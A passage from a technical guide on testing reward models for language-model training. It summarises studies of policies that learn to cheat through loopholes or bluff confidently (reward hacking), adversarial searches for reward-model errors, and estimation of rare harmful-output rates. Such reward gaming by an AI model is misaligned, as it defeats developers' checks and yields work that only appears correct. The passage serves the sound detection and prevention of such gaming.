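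How long a pilot should be depends on when cheating takes over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this in coding tasks, using 325 training runs with two known loopholes. It defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers cheat. A policy that cheated more before training did not necessarily reach this point sooner. The onset depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers sampled per problem, and it varied between runs with identical settings. Presenting easy problems before hard ones made cheating worse, and sampling more answers made the onset earlier.

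They then built a simulator that tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a cheat and anything else for each problem. It learns from completed runs how each batch of answers changes those probabilities. After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset of cheating for a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of the larger model had an error of 23.5%, probably because the onset varies so much from run to run. They also used the simulator to find problem orders that let training continue 96.6% longer before cheating took over.

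The simulator needs reference runs on the same set of problems and a detector for the cheating. It forecasts when a known failure will take over, so a developer still has to find the failure first. The results also mean two pilot runs are too few to predict timing. A cautious developer will run at least one pilot past the planned amount of optimization and keep labelling checkpoints during the real run.

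### Search for failures and estimate their rates

A deliberate search can find errors that the pilots missed. In the Adv-RM experiments by Bukharin and colleagues, training one attacker took 192 GPU hours, the same as training an ordinary policy. Attackers tend to produce similar answers, so the developer should group them by similarity and label only a few from each group. With 60 labels, that could mean five answers from each of 12 groups.

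Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can find behaviour too rare to matter, or miss common behaviour because it looks in the wrong place. The developer therefore also has to estimate how often the initial policy produces each failure.

Ordinary sampling is a slow way to measure small rates. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 10,000 random samples per request produced at least one harmful response for 74% of them.

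To measure such rates with fewer samples, they shifted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers, which made those answers more common. They then reweighted the answers to correct for the shift, as Uesato and colleagues did for difficult starting situations. This let them estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Five hundred ordinary samples without a failure would give only an upper bound of 0.6%.

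The method requires access to the model's internals and an automatic judge, and it can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. A harmless rewording of a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so the rate for one prompt is a poor estimate of the rate for others.

Jones and colleagues addressed that problem by forecasting the worst result among many prompts from a much smaller sample. For each tested prompt, they measured the probability $p$ of the unwanted behaviour and transformed it:

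$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Among the most dangerous prompts, $\psi$ should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. This line was fitted to the ten highest values and then extended.

For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces a failure 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 does so 1% of the time. Each tenfold increase in prompts then reduces $-\log p$ by a third. The line predicts failure rates of 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 12.9% for the worst in 100,000.

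Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts were too low 72% of the time.

For a reward model, $p$ could be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer to a prompt and that answer scores above some level. Sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts produces 100,000 answers, which again require an automatic check. The forecasts also assume that later prompts resemble the tested ones and that the policy stays the same. Training changes the policy, so a developer would have to repeat the forecast at later checkpoints.

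### Use perturbed failures as regression tests

A perturbed failure takes almost no effort to make and gives the same result every time, so it is useful for checking that an old fault has not returned. Software developers call this a regression test. After every change to the reward model, the developer can rerun the test on thousands of scrambled solutions, answers cut off after the first sentence, and videos paired with the wrong instruction. The 40 labels in the budget are for checking that these perturbations turn successes into failures.

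Perturbation can also identify the cause of a failure found during training. If a policy learns to write a long introduction and no solution, the developer can vary the length, wording and formatting one at a time to see which raises the score. The developer then adds the new versions to the regression tests. A high pass rate on these tests is weak evidence about the next policy, because they cover only faults the developer already knows.

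### Hold out an optimizer, a seed and a class of failure

The reward model may learn to reject the collected failures without learning what is wrong with them, as the Go programs did with particular rings of stones. The final test checks for this in three ways, which the developer has to choose before making any repairs.

One training run uses the planned optimizer with a new seed, and another uses a different optimizer, such as PPO if the pilots used GRPO. Both run for the full planned length, and labellers judge 100 random outputs from the end of each. If neither sample contains a failure of the kind being tested, the upper bound on the rate of such failures is 3% for each run's final policy. Other seeds may still produce different failures.

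The held-out class needs no extra labels. The developer picks one class of failure from the earlier steps, such as confident bluffs, and keeps every example of it out of the reward model's training data. If the repaired reward model gives low scores to the other classes but still scores bluffs too high, the repair was too narrow. The drawback is that the reward model cannot learn from the held-out examples.

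Accurate labels matter most in this test because the answers that fool the reward model may fool people too. If labellers catch only a share $s$ of real failures and find none in $n$ outputs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/(ns)$. In one reading experiment described earlier, people approved 65% of the trained policy's wrong answers. If labellers did equally badly, finding no failures in 100 outputs would give an upper bound of 8.6% instead of 3%. Labellers should therefore have more time and better information than the people who supplied the reward model's training data, and a second person should judge some outputs without seeing the first label.

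### Report errors by source and score band

A single average over all these examples would mostly reflect how many of each kind the developer collected. If a reward model judges 95% of 500 perturbed failures correctly but only 40% of 50 failures from the pilots, its average accuracy is 90%. The report needs a separate row for each kind of example, including best-of-n winners and attacks, showing the accuracy and the number of examples.

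Errors at different scores also have very different effects. Zhang and colleagues analysed a case in which the initial outputs' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. From their formulas, the share of the optimized policy's outputs that score between $a$ and $b$ is

$$\frac{e^{b/\beta} - e^{a/\beta}}{e^{1/\beta} - 1}$$

At $1/\beta = 10$, 63% of outputs come from the top tenth of the scale and only 0.7% from the bottom half. At $1/\beta = 20$, 86% come from the top tenth. If a developer reports the failure rate in each band, others can recalculate the overall failure rate for a stronger or weaker optimizer, provided the outputs within each band stay similar as the policy changes.

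### Frozen test sets and repeated collection

All these examples become outdated as the policy changes. One response is to keep collecting failures and updating the reward model. Another is to freeze the test set and accept that it will slowly become less relevant.

When two versions of a reward model are scored on the same frozen test set, a difference in their scores can't come from a difference in the examples. Other teams can repeat the test, and each run costs little. But frozen tests can become too easy. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench, and they report that reward models scored about 20 points lower on it on average.

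The argument for collecting failures repeatedly is that only the current policy can show which failures it now produces. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this with a gold model, alternating between training the policy and updating the reward model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimization remained. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was the most robust approach, though it left less room for the policy to improve.

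Fresh labels can also be more useful than old ones. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) updated the reward model and the policy continuously as preferences arrived. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched a standard method that used 200,000 labels collected in advance. They extrapolate that the advantage will reach a factor of 1,000 with a million labels. Their method also uses estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to choose informative comparisons, so fresh data explains only part of the gain.

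Updating the reward can also do harm. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired hand-written rewards, several competing methods became unstable or got worse as they received more preferences. Their own method mainly lowers the scores of overrated behaviour and preserves the comparisons the original reward got right. Without those restrictions, the updated reward began to overrate poor actions by the reference policy.

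Some recent methods avoid new labels by letting the reward model grade the policy's answers and learn from its own grades. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) treats answers that score above the expected value for their prompt as good and the rest as bad. This raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%, and the resulting policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 51.7% to 54.2%. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activity and retrains only a small part of it at each step, using pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 5.2 to 8.0 points.

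These gains are real, but neither method has an independent source of truth. If a bluff gets the highest score, the second method uses it as the preferred answer, and the update reinforces the mistake. Such methods may help a reward model apply what it has already learned to new text, but someone has to supply an outside label to correct an error the model makes with high confidence.

A developer can combine the two approaches by keeping a frozen set for comparisons and collecting a separate, dated batch of new failures after each update. The developer keeps the final test out of both until it is used. Once its result has led to a change in the reward model, its examples can join the regression tests, and the next final test needs new training runs.
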